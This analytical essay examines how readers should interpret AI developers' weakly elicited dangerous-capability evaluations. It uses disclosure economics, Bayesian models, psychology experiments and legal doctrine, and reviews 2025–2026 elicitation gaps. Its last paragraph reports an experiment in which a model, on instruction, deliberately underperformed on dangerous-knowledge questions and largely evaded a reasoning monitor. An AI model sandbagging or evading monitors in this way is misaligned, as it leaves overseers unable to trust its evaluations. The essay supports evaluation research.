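A sender with 50 balls can almost always produce an A, so the receiver learns almost nothing from seeing one. Senders in the experiment who had only one ball showed it 66% of the time. When they had 10 or 50 and could show one, they nearly always did, and it was usually good. A minority refused to show good balls from a yellow urn, apparently because they disliked misleading people. This made the messages more informative than the theory predicts.

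Receivers became more sceptical as the number of balls grew, but not sceptical enough. Their errors were about equally large whether senders had hidden evidence or selected it, but selection caused more error overall because it was far more common. Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring senders to show a fixed number of results achieves little when they have many to choose from, because they already show that number.

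A developer with several benchmarks, scaffolds and budgets can easily have 50 combinations to choose from, and readers rarely know the number.

### When another attempt can only bring bad news

In most of these models, an extra test is attractive because the sender can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Dangerous-capability testing differs because the favourable result is that the AI system fails the task. A developer can produce that result by not trying very hard, and further attempts can only overturn it. None of the papers above covers this case, so the argument below extends their reasoning and is not a published result.

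Suppose each independent attempt finds the capability in a dangerous model with probability 0.3 and never finds it in a safe one. By Kaur's formula for repeated failures, *n* attempts without a success give a likelihood ratio of 0.7ⁿ. The table starts from a 20% chance that the model is dangerous.

| Attempts | Likelihood ratio if none succeeds | Chance of danger if none succeeds | Chance that the developer finds the capability |
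|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 15% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 4% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.7% | 19% |

Ten failed attempts at a dangerous task are strong evidence that a model is safe, but only if the developer has reported every attempt. A dangerous model would fail ten times in about 14 tries, so if the developer could leave out the successes, a report of ten failures would prove nothing. The attempts must also be independent. If a fault in the scaffold makes every attempt fail, ten attempts provide little more evidence than one.

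Suppose readers will accept the model only if they think the chance of danger is 5% or less. Acceptance is worth 100 to the developer and rejection nothing. If the developer finds the capability, it must act on the finding, which loses it 50. It loses nothing by making attempts. Four clean attempts would leave the chance of danger at about 5.7%, so the developer needs five.

If readers can check the number of attempts, the developer runs exactly five, because a sixth would add risk without earning anything more. Five attempts give it an 83% chance of a clean record and a 17% chance of a loss, for an expected payoff of about 83 − 8 = 75.

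Suppose readers can't check how many attempts a developer made, but believe its claim to have tested "extensively" and take that to mean five. The developer would do better to make the same claim after one attempt or none, since each attempt risks finding something and adds no credibility. With no attempts, it would collect the full 100. Readers who understand this will ignore the claim and reject the model, so the developer has no reason to run even one attempt for their benefit. Both sides are worse off than if readers could count the attempts, because five would then have satisfied everyone.

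Secrecy therefore leads the developer to test less here, the opposite of its effect in Henry's model. Henry's sender tests more in secret because the receiver can count the favourable results and notice if there are too few. A developer that publishes complete, checkable logs is in much the same position as Henry's sender, because readers who expect ten attempts and see five will wonder about the other five.

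Making attempts countable may not be enough to get developers to test. Without the 5% requirement, the developer's payoff might rise in proportion to readers' confidence. A clean record would then raise that confidence and a discovery would eliminate it, and on average the two effects cancel out. The developer would still face the loss of 50, so it would prefer not to test. Developers have a reason to test if readers insist on a standard, or if developers already know something about their models. In the second case, willingness to be tested is informative, as it was with the compulsory strong pass. If five attempts were required, a developer sure that its model is dangerous would expect to lose about 25 and would not try.

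A developer may also have its own reasons to find out whether its model is dangerous. Suppose it would eventually lose an amount *L* from releasing a dangerous model, through lawsuits, lost customers or harm it cares about. If readers would accept the model anyway, finding the dangerous capability changes the developer's payoff from 100 − *L* to −50. The developer gains from finding it whenever *L* is more than 150, so it will keep looking even if nobody counts the attempts. The prediction that developers stop early therefore applies to those that expect to bear only a small part of the harm.

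A developer's decision to test harder also depends on who can reveal a bad result. In an example from Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2017), *Disclosure and Choice*, an agent chooses between a project that always yields 4 and a gamble that yields 0 or 6 with equal probability. The agent wants an observer, who can't see the choice, to expect a high yield. An observer who expects the safe project will take silence to mean 4, so the agent is tempted to gamble, announce a 6 and hide a 0. If a challenger is more likely than the agent to have evidence of the outcome, the agent instead becomes too cautious. The strong pass is a similar gamble for a developer, who has more reason to skip it if an employee, an auditor or a court is likely to reveal a bad result.

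### Duties to publish and the choice not to know

A developer required to publish every test result, as a remedy for selective reporting, can comply by not testing. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) examined this problem in a model where, as Herresthal describes it, a seller can learn a product's quality from a single free test. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers are suspicious of silence, so the seller takes the test and reveals good quality. If disclosure is compulsory, the seller does not test and buyers believe the seller's claim not to know the quality, so they learn less than they would under voluntary disclosure.

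If a developer must publish any result it has, readers can believe it when it says it has not run the test. Suppose readers expect a strong-pass score of 40 on average. They will treat a developer that has not run the test as if it had scored 40. If it runs the test, its score will also be 40 on average, so it expects to gain nothing from testing, and even a small cost is enough to deter it.

Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) extends the analysis to firms with different testing costs. Firms don't initially know how risky their products are. Consumers can't see whether a firm has tested or what testing would cost it.

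Suppose a product is equally likely to be harmless or very harmful. A firm earns 25 if consumers know its product is harmless, 1 if they know it is very harmful, and 9 if nobody knows. (These profits follow from the model with a straight-line demand curve.) If the firm must publish its result, testing yields 25 or 1, an average of 13, which is 4 more than it earns without testing. If it can stay silent and consumers assume that silent firms haven't tested, testing yields 25 or 9, an average of 17 and a gain of 8. Once half of firms test, consumers suspect that a silent firm may be hiding a bad result, so it earns only about 5.4, and the gain from testing rises to almost 10. A firm whose test costs 6 will therefore run it only if it may hide a bad result.

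Firms thus run more tests and release more good news when disclosure is voluntary. Mandatory disclosure leads them to run fewer tests, but they must reveal any bad results. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society. Readers of dangerous-capability evaluations most need the bad results, so extra tests are worth less to them if developers hide those results. The extra tests still have some value if the developer acts on them privately.

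More testing isn't always better. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that can raise the value of something from mere foreknowledge. He finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. Buyers may need the freedom to stay silent, or they might not look for useful information at all. The strong pass can raise value, because a developer that finds a dangerous capability can add safeguards before release. Each run also costs only about $10, so wasteful testing is a minor concern.

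A duty to publish need not discourage testing if the law also requires the test. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, compulsory disclosure would not deter them from doing so. Actual rules leave some testing optional. American bicycle manufacturers, for example, must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. If a rule required a hacking evaluation without specifying a token budget, developers could likewise comply by running the weak test.

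Strict liability also removes the problem in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Firms pay for all the harm their products cause, however careful they were. Consumers know they will be compensated, so information about risk doesn't affect what they buy, and disclosure rules make no difference. If firms are liable only when they were careless, the problem remains. Strict liability works less well for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

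Buyers may also have good reason to infer something from the lack of a result. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms already have different beliefs about their own products, consumers will infer that a firm that chose not to test is riskier than average. Suppose that, before running the strong pass, a third of developers expect a score of 20, a third expect 40 and a third expect 60. All must publish any result, and each wants readers to expect a low score. If nobody tested, readers would assume 40. The developers that expect 20 would therefore test, and readers would then assume 50 for the rest. Those that expect 40 would then test too, leaving only the developers that expect 60 without a test.

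This is unravelling again, except that readers draw their conclusion from the decision to test and not from a hidden result. The unravelling depends on the test being cheap. If developers minded the expense of testing as much as looking 15 points more dangerous, those that expect a result of 20 would still test, but those that expect 40 would not, because testing would make them look only 10 points safer. A developer that hasn't tested can plausibly say that it doesn't know how dangerous its model is if the test is expensive, but if the test is cheap, that answer suggests it expected a bad result.

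The choice of rule also depends on what each side already knows. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, mandatory disclosure gives the ideal outcome if buyers and sellers start with the same information, but not if sellers already know more about what they are selling. Voluntary disclosure can then be better under certain conditions. The second case is more relevant here because developers nearly always know more about their models than readers do.

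Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find that tougher monitoring of a duty to publish reduces selective reporting but also reduces the search for information, so the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting. A regulator can instead choose when to ask for more evidence. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026), in *When to Request Evidence?*, study an agent who always wants the same decision and can test secretly at a cost. If the agent would exploit a fixed schedule of tests, the decision-maker should be more inclined to request another test after a report that favours the agent. In a safety evaluation, the regulator should therefore be more inclined to ask for the strong elicitation pass after a low score, since that result favours the developer.

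Evidence from clinical trials is mixed on whether compulsory disclosure discourages testing. According to a summary by the business school NEOMA, a 2025 study by Hsu, Lee, Moon and Oh found that some companies scaled back their trials after reporting became mandatory. New drugs were safer, but there were fewer of them. In contrast, Wang found in *Learning from Failure* that companies began significantly more trials after the United States extended mandatory reporting to trials of unapproved products. Most of the increase came from trials of existing drugs.

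Neither result tests the theory directly. Drug companies can learn from their rivals' published failures, which may lead them to run fewer or different trials even if they have nothing to hide. They also can't sell a new drug without trials, whereas an AI developer can often release a model without the strong pass. AI developers could therefore be more tempted than drug companies to remain ignorant, although the strong pass costs far less than a trial.

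## When a weak safety result should lower confidence

A low score on a weak test is some evidence that a model is safe, but the lack of a reported pass on a stronger test can be some evidence that it isn't. We can combine the two in a single likelihood ratio to tell when the report as a whole is evidence against safety.

### The calculation

The ratio uses three probabilities:

- *q* is the chance that the weak test misses a dangerous capability, so that a dangerous model scores low.
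- *s* is the chance that the developer of a safe model publishes a strong pass.
- *h* is the chance that the developer of a dangerous model publishes one, given that the model scored low on the weak test.

For simplicity, assume that safe models always score low. A dangerous model then leads to a weak-only report (a low weak score and no strong pass) with probability *q*(1 − *h*), and a safe model does so with probability 1 − *s*. Therefore

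likelihood ratio = *q*(1 − *h*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

Suppose 20 of every 100 developers have a dangerous model and the weak test misses half of these, so *q* is 0.5. Ten dangerous models score high, and their developers have no low score to report. The other 90 developers, 80 with safe models and 10 with dangerous ones, have a low score. If a developer reports only the weak result, the probability that its model is safe depends on which of the 90 also publish a pass on the strong test.

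| *s* | *h* | Weak-only reports, safe models | Weak-only reports, dangerous models | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 10 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 5 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 56% |

In the first two rows, the omission is unrelated to whether the model is dangerous. Its terms cancel, the ratio equals *q*, and the low score lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 11%. In the last row, nine in ten developers with safe models publish a strong pass and no developer with a dangerous model does. This removes most of the safe models from the weak-only group, so the chance of danger rises to 56% even though the score is just as low. If only half of the developers with safe models publish a strong pass, the effect of the omission exactly offsets that of the low score, and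 the chance of danger stays at 20%.

The report counts against safety when the ratio exceeds one, which happens when (1 − *h*) ÷ (1 − *s*) is greater than 1 ÷ *q*. If *q* is 0.5, the report counts against safety only if developers with dangerous models leave out the strong pass more than twice as often as developers with safe ones.

This condition is harder to meet when the weak test is better. If the test missed only 5% of dangerous models, the practice in the last row would give a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5, and the report would still support safety. If it missed 90% of them and no developer with a dangerous model published a strong pass, the report would count against safety when more than a tenth of developers with safe models published a strong pass. A missing strong pass therefore matters little when the weak test had a wide margin, but a great deal when the model had little chance to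 succeed.

The exact figures deserve less trust than their direction. Raising *s* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the ratio and increases the chance of danger from 56% to 71%, and at 0.99 it reaches 93%. No reader can estimate a company's habits that precisely. Small changes in *h* matter much less. If the strong pass missed a tenth of dangerous models and developers published nine in ten of those favourable results, *h* would be 0.09 and the chance of danger would fall only from 56% to 53%.

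### When some developers never run a strong pass

Developers differ, and a reader may not know which kind wrote the report. Suppose that some are selective, publishing a strong pass for 90% of their safe models and none of their dangerous ones, while the rest never run a strong pass. If *m* is the share of selective developers, and both groups have equally dangerous models, the ratio becomes

likelihood ratio = *q* ÷ (1 − 0.9*m*)

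With *q* at 0.5, this exceeds one only when *m* is above 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56%. (The match with the 56% chance of danger in the table is a coincidence.) A weak-only report leaves the chance of danger at 14% if a quarter of developers are selective and at about 19% if half are, but raises it to 28% if three-quarters are. A reader who thinks half of developers are hiding something whenever they can should therefore still find the report very slightly reassuring.

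Selective developers with safe models nearly always publish the strong pass, so few of their reports are weak-only. At the break-even point, selective developers write only one in five of the weak-only reports. The chance that the model is dangerous is 56% for those reports and 11% for the rest, so the weighted average is the original 20%.

A reader who knows the company's record can do better than apply an industry average. A developer that published a strong pass for its last model evidently runs strong tests at least some of the time. Unless it has since changed its practice for some unrelated reason, the reader should treat it as selective and use 56%. Omitting the strong test should cause more alarm if the company has a good record or a demanding testing policy, and much less if it has never published such a test.

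The mixture also assumes that selective developers are no more likely than others to have a dangerous model. But the companies that can afford elaborate testing tend to build the most capable models, so a reader should assign their models a higher probability of being dangerous before considering their reports.

### Hidden results and private knowledge

The same numbers can come from a developer that hides a bad result or from one that never obtains it, because the formula has no term for dishonesty.

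The bottom row of the table could arise in two ways. In the first, nine in ten developers run the strong pass with no idea what it will show, then publish the score if it is low and hide it if it is high. In the second, developers can tell from daily work with a model whether it is dangerous. Nine in ten of those with safe models run the strong pass and publish the score, while those with dangerous models don't run it, so nobody hides a result. In both cases, 8 developers with safe models and 10 with dangerous ones publish only the weak score, so a model with only a weak score published has a 56% chance of being dangerous.

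More generally, the chance of publishing a strong pass is the chance of running it multiplied by the chance of publishing it once the developer has the result:

*s* = P(run | safe) × P(publish | run, safe)

*h* = P(run | dangerous) × P(publish | run, dangerous)

Only these products enter the likelihood ratio, so a reader who sees only the weak score does not need to know at which step the developer stopped. Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues make a similar observation about debate in *The lady doth protest too much!*, a study of how people judge arguments. When a speaker argues for one side and leaves out a better reason, listeners may assume that the better reason is false or that the speaker doesn't know whether it is true.

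A developer's private knowledge can have this effect without being certain. Suppose that engineers' hunches about whether a model is safe are right 80% of the time, for safe and dangerous models alike. The developer runs the strong pass only when the hunch is favourable, and publishes every result. Then *s* is 0.8 and *h* is 0.2, which gives a ratio of 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 2. A weak-only report raises the chance of danger to 33%, even though the developer withheld no results.

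The distinction matters if an auditor later confirms that the developer never ran the strong pass. Where developers run it without knowing what to expect, this finding lowers the chance of danger from 56% to 11%. Of the 18 weak-only reports, 9 conceal a bad result, and the audit rules those out. The other 9 come from 8 developers with safe models and 1 with a dangerous one. Where developers avoid the test because they already suspect the answer, the chance stays at 56%. An audit for hidden results is therefore reassuring only if the developer had no reason to expect a bad result.

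### Three baselines for a fall in confidence

Whether a weak-only report lowers confidence depends on what it is compared with. The likelihood ratio measures how the report should change readers' prior belief, which is 20% in the example. A developer deciding whether to publish has more reason to compare the report with silence, since staying silent wouldn't return readers to that prior belief. A critic who calls the report misleading is comparing what readers should believe with the 11% they would reach by taking the low score at face value.

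The comparison with silence requires an assumption about who stays silent. Suppose that of 400 developers, 100 never publish evaluations whatever their models are like, and 20 of those have dangerous models. The other 300 test their models as before, and 60 of those models are dangerous. Half of those 60 score high on the weak test, and their developers also publish nothing. Of the 130 silent developers, 50 then have dangerous models, so a silent developer's model has a 38% chance of being dangerous.

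The table shows how a weak-only report compares with each baseline as developers with safe models publish the strong pass more often. Developers with dangerous models never publish it.

| *s* | Chance of danger after a weak-only report | Against 20% before it | Against 38% after silence | Against 11% at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | lower | lower | equal |
| 0.25 | 14% | lower | lower | higher |
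| 0.5 | 20% | equal | lower | higher |
| 0.7 | 29% | higher | lower | higher |
| 0.9 | 56% | higher | higher | higher |

At 0.7, the report should make readers more worried about the model than they were before reading it, but the developer still looks better than if it had published nothing. A company may therefore gain from publishing a weak test even when the result counts against it.

At 0.9, the weak-only report looks worse than silence, as good news sometimes does in Harbaugh and To's model. Developers who understood this would stop publishing such reports, which would make silence more suspicious. The result also depends on enough developers being silent by habit for others to hide among them. If fewer than one in nine were, silence would imply more than a 56% chance of danger, and publishing the weak-only report would again be the better choice.

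### The Stick Contest

People do sometimes lower their belief after hearing weak evidence in its favour. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, explain it by the listener's expectation that a speaker who wants to persuade will show the best evidence available. (This Barnett is not the co-author of *Declare and Justify*.)

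Their model starts with a literal listener, who takes all evidence at face value. The speaker must tell the truth but can choose which true thing to show, and tends to choose whatever would move the literal listener furthest towards the speaker's side. In the experiment they ran, the rule comes down to

chance of showing a piece of evidence ∝ (literal listener's belief after seeing it)^β

where the belief is in the speaker's side and β measures the speaker's bias. A speaker with a β of zero chooses at random, while one with a very large β always shows the strongest piece. The "pragmatic" listener knows this and works backwards with Bayes' rule, asking how likely the speaker would have been to show this piece if the claim were true and if it were false. A biased speaker with a good case would probably have shown something better, so a weak piece suggests a bad case.

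To test the model, Barnett and colleagues devised a game called the Stick Contest. Five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, are hidden from a judge, who has to decide whether they average more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants can see all five sticks, and each shows the judge one. One contestant wins if the judge decides "longer" and the other if the judge decides "shorter". The judge knows these rules.

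The 723 participants first saw an example set of sticks measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which stick each contestant would show. Then they played the judge, saw one stick from one contestant and gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The weakest helpful evidence was a 6-inch stick from the "longer" contestant or a 4-inch stick from the "shorter" one.

A weak stick counted against the contestant only among participants who thought it was the contestant's best. About two-thirds of participants (485) had expected contestants to show their strongest stick, and after seeing weak evidence, their average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7, well below the neutral 50. The other 238 had expected contestants to show something weaker first, and their average was 50.1.

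Both groups could have inferred more from the evidence than they did. If stick lengths are spread evenly between 1 and 9 inches, and one of the five sticks, chosen at random, is 6 inches long, there is a 58% chance that the five average more than 5 inches. If the 6-inch stick is the longest of the five, the chance is only about 4% (1 in 24). The average answer of 34.7 was far above that, although people who weren't sure that the contestant had shown the longest stick had reason to answer higher than 4. Receivers in the disclosure experiments similarly inferred less than they could have.

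Barnett and colleagues also compared their model with older ones, in which people judge evidence against a fixed standard without thinking about the speaker. The version that included each person's expectations fitted best, but its lead was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The difference between the two groups is better evidence, but it is still a correlation. The experimenters did not assign people their expectations, and those who expected the strongest stick may have differed in other ways, such as paying closer attention. Everyone also played the contestant's part first, which may have prompted them to think about the contestant's choices.

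The signalling model can give a value of *s* for the safety report. Suppose a developer has a safe model and both results, but shows only one. For a literal reader, the weak score makes safety 89% likely and the strong pass makes it certain. Barnett and colleagues estimated β at 2.26 for their participants. At that value, the developer would show the strong pass 57% of the time, since (1 ÷ 0.89)^2.26 is about 1.3. A developer with a dangerous model would never show the strong pass. The likelihood ratio is then 1.15, and a weak-only report raises the chance of danger only from 20% to 22%. With a β of 20, *s* would be 0.91 and the chance of danger would rise to 59%. An estimate from a stick game can't show how companies behave, but the calculation suggests that a mild preference for showing strong evidence isn't enough to make a weak report strong evidence of danger.

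### When strong evidence looks suspicious

Some participants who expected a weaker stick may have thought that a contestant would avoid looking too partisan. Perfors, Navarro and Shafto (2018), in *Stronger evidence isn't always better*, found that people hold back for what may be this reason. They asked 566 people to imagine being journalists writing about either climate change or a local election, with room to quote up to three interviewees. Each participant had 5, 10 or 15 interviewees to choose from. All but one of the interviewees were at least 90% confident of the same thing, and the other strongly disagreed. Most participants quoted the dissenter, and they were just as likely to do so with 15 interviewees as with 5. In a second study, 571 people read such articles, and those whose article had no dissenter were far more likely to call the journalist biased.

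If developers reasoned like this, even those with safe models might leave out their best evidence, and *s* would be lower. But they seem to have little reason to, since a strong pass looks less one-sided than a weak test. The full curve of scores against budget includes any successes the model had at high budgets as well as its failures at low ones.

Pulapura and colleagues describe another way strong arguments can backfire. In their experiment, people who heard a speaker give seemingly unnecessary reasons for an action inferred that the speaker had expected someone to disagree. The reasons also seemed less persuasive as a result, though this finding was less conclusive. A long defence of a model that nobody had thought dangerous could raise doubts in this way. A strong pass on a test of a frontier model's hacking ability is unlikely to, because informed readers already want to know the result.

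### Faint praise

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, studied weak reports from sources who ought to have something better to say. They gave 95 students at Cardiff University an application from James, a fictional school pupil who wanted to study mathematics. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, both before and after reading a reference. The weak reference said he was punctual and did his best to look smart.

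The remark about James's punctuality lowered the students' ratings when it came from the teacher who had taught him mathematics throughout his A-level course. When it came from a tutor who met him once a term, the ratings did not change reliably. Among students who had first read the teacher's strong praise of his mathematical ability, the remark raised the ratings slightly. The contrast between the teacher and the tutor was fairly weak, since it only just passed a one-sided statistical test.

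Harris and colleagues explain the fall by how complete readers take a source to be. If a railway timetable doesn't list Oxford, a traveller concludes that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. A reference is less complete than a timetable, but a mathematics teacher would normally mention mathematical talent. Their condition for faint praise to hurt is

P(no mention | good at maths) < P(no mention | not good at maths)

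This corresponds to *s* being greater than *h*. The condition is easier to meet for James's reference than for the safety report. Punctuality is almost no evidence of mathematical ability, so the praise has a likelihood ratio close to one, and even a slight suspicion about the omission lowers belief. A low score on a weak test usually provides some evidence of its own, which the suspicion has to outweigh. The two cases are most alike when the test is so weak that nearly every model would score low.

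The students also estimated these probabilities. Of the 62 who received only the weak reference, four gave estimates that did not meet the condition, and none of the four lowered their rating. This fits the theory, but four people are too few to test it. A later version of the work, *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013), describes the fall in belief as an inference from "critical missing evidence".

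An academic group with little money is in the tutor's position. Readers don't expect it to have run a 50-million-token test, so they can take its weak result mostly at face value. The same result deserves more suspicion when it comes from a large developer, which is in the teacher's position. A developer that publishes both tests loses nothing by including the weak one, just as James lost nothing when the teacher praised his mathematics first.

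### Falls in belief that have nothing to do with the speaker

The best-known experiments on the weak evidence effect point to a different cause. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2011), in *When good evidence goes bad*, compared people who received weak evidence with people who received none. In one question, which Brown University (2011) reproduced, people read that widespread use of hybrid and electric cars could reduce carbon emissions. Some also read that the Senate had passed a bill offering a $250 tax credit for buying one. Those who read about the credit thought it less likely that a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Yet other people who judged the credit separately rated it as evidence in favour.

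*Perceiving Speaker's Certainty* (Fang and Li, 2025) quotes another of the questions, which asked whether Afghanistan would have a stable government in five years. People thought this much less likely if they had read that the European Union was sending 9,000 troops.

The effect also appeared when money was at stake. Scharfenberg (2011) recounts in *The "Weak Evidence Effect"* that 98 people could take $10 for certain or receive $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives in 2010. The bet had the higher expected payoff for anyone who thought the Republicans' chance was above one in three. People who had just read that a Denver newspaper had endorsed a Republican in a close race were less likely to take the bet.

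Fernbach and colleagues think that people focus on the cause they are given and neglect others. Someone who hears about a $250 credit imagines how far $250 would go, while someone who hears of no particular cause thinks of fuel prices or better batteries and finds the outcome more plausible. They also considered the explanation behind the Stick Contest, that people take weak evidence to mean no stronger evidence exists, and concluded that their second experiment ruled it out. One of their everyday examples also seems to favour neglect. People bet less on milk spoiling after reading that the refrigerator had lost power for 30 minutes, although nobody was arguing that the milk would spoil.

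Other explanations are possible for particular questions. One commenter in an online discussion of the paper noted that a $250 credit also suggests Congress will give electric cars only token support. Bhui and Gershman (2020), in *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages*, tested this kind of reasoning with a car-rental company's boast that it tried harder because it was number two. The effect of such a message depended on participants' beliefs about the market, as a Bayesian model predicted. Barnett and colleagues accept that several mechanisms can produce the effect, and claim only that theirs explains why the effect depends on what people expect of the speaker.

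The disagreement matters to readers of safety reports because only some of these losses of confidence are justified. A reader who neglects other reasons to think a model is safe would become less confident even if the omission of a further test had nothing to do with danger, in which case the chance of danger should fall from 20% to 11%. Suppose someone felt fairly sure that a model was safe because it is small and its predecessors were harmless, then lost confidence after reading an unimpressive test result. They may simply have stopped thinking about the size and the predecessors. Feeling that a weak report is a bad sign is therefore poor evidence that it is one. The reader still has to ask whether a developer with a safe model would have been much more likely to publish something better.

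### Missing evidence in court

Courts have a long-standing rule about evidence that a party could have given but didn't. In *Blatch v Archer* (1774), Lord Mansfield, the English Chief Justice, said that courts should weigh evidence by what one side could have produced and the other could have contradicted. *The Law of Evidence in Civil Cases* (1974), a Canadian treatise by Sopinka and Lederman, describes the rule that grew out of this. If a party could have clarified the facts by giving evidence but didn't, the court may infer that the evidence would have been unfavourable.

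The first part of Mansfield's maxim fits a missing strong pass well, since a run that costs $10 is plainly within a developer's power. The second part matters once a model is public, because outsiders can then run the 50-million-token version themselves and contradict the developer. If many capable groups have tried and none has reported a high score, the weak result deserves more weight.

The English Court of Appeal said in *Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1997) that a court may draw an adverse inference from a witness's absence or silence "in certain circumstances". Likewise, the inference in the formula depends on how much more often people with a bad case leave such evidence out than people with a good one.

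The law also has a reason for the rule that the formula does not include. *Nonproduction of Witnesses as Deliberative Evidence*, an article in an American law journal, defends the rule as a way to press litigants to produce their best evidence. It traces the idea to an early eighteenth-century case in which a chimney-sweep's boy found a jewel. A goldsmith kept the stone and wouldn't produce it, so the judge told the jury to assume that it was of the finest quality. The jury did not have to believe this was likely. The assumption gave future litigants in the goldsmith's position a reason to produce the evidence.

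A reader who only wants an accurate opinion of one model should not make that assumption. If developers omit the strong pass equally often for safe and dangerous models, the right answer remains 11%, no matter how easy the test was to run. A regulator who will read many more reports can reasonably treat the omission more harshly than the evidence alone justifies, so that the next developer runs the test and publishes the result.

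## Why published evaluations are weak: concealment, neglect or good reasons

How much a missing strongly elicited test should worry readers depends on whether developers with dangerous models omit it more often than developers with safe ones. Nobody has measured this directly, because that would require strongly elicited results for many models whose developers published none. But each possible explanation implies a different pattern of weak testing. If developers are hiding bad results, their testing should be weakest where a high score would harm them most and outsiders can't easily check. If they are careless, developers with nothing to hide should test just as weakly. If they have good reasons, testing should be weak mainly where a stronger test would be slow, expensive or hazardous, or couldn't change any decision.

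### Three cases from 2025

In 2025 critics pointed to three large elicitation gaps in developers' safety testing. One involved RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks built by METR. Anthropic ran part of it on two of its models and reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier reported a score of 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by 0.30, ten times the difference Anthropic found between its two models. The testers may have allowed different amounts of time or numbers of attempts, so poor work by Anthropic may not explain the whole gap.

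Concealment is a poor explanation for this case. METR's higher figure already existed, so a low score could hardly hide what Sonnet 3.6 could do. Anthropic also got a low score from the old model, where it had little to gain from one. This suggests a routine set-up that nobody had compared with outside results. The oversight was still convenient, because a low score on research tasks supports the argument that a model needs no extra safeguards.

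Meta ran some of its hacking tests with very poor elicitation and concluded that they ruled out dangerous capabilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model was not dangerous at hacking, so the conclusion was right even though the tests couldn't support it. This is a case of a developer with a safe model reporting only weakly elicited results. It also suggests a motive for leaving out strongly elicited results even when the model is safe. If a test is so easy that a harmless model can get full marks, its developer may prefer not to publish a score that looks alarming.

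Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Allowing several attempts is realistic because researchers can often try repeatedly and keep the best result. OpenAI and Anthropic were also allowing only one attempt on such tasks at the time, so the low figure reflected a common practice. DeepMind published the correction itself, which a company trying to hide the higher number would not have done.

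Biology tests from the same period are also hard to explain as concealment. OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or clearly beat experts on three of four tests, and said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Publishing scores above the experts' would not have helped a developer that was using weak tests to look harmless. The main complaint was that OpenAI never explained why such results were compatible with safety. OpenAI has since made its reasoning somewhat easier to follow. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests used to assess each capability level separately from "additional informational assessments".

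### Weak testing by people with nothing to hide

Academic researchers seldom have a model of their own to defend, so their habits give some idea of how common weak testing would be without a commercial motive. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models. It used a general index of capability to compare the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points a year.

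The 10.45-point gap depends partly on estimated test dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The findings about missing information are more useful for comparison with developers. Of the full-text articles on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21% reported whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. Readers of the other 79% can't tell whether a poor result came from the model or the setting.

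Gringras and Salahshoor say they do not suspect individual researchers of bad faith, and they did not test what caused the pattern. They mention publication delays and lack of access to the best models as possible causes, among others. These two don't apply to a developer, which has its newest model and plenty of computing power. The study therefore makes it plausible that a developer left its settings unreported through carelessness, but gives weaker evidence that carelessness explains a small budget.

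Small shortcomings in a test can also combine into a large gap. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, nine aspects of a test, such as prompts, tools and scaffold, each bring out 95% of what the model could do. If the losses multiply independently, the test captures 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of the model's full capability. At 90% each, it captures about 39%. In practice these aspects interact and can compensate for one another, but a tester could still miss much of a model's ability without intending to.

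Specialist evaluators make mistakes of this kind too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects faults that people found by reading the detailed records of test runs. On some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and adding missing tools frequently improved performance by over 10%. METR has no model to sell and its main work is measuring capabilities, yet a scoring bug in one of its own test suites made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% less capable than it was.

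A low score can mislead even the developer. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor of its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions the model had deliberately got wrong. Because OpenAI instructed the model to behave this way, the experiment does not show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

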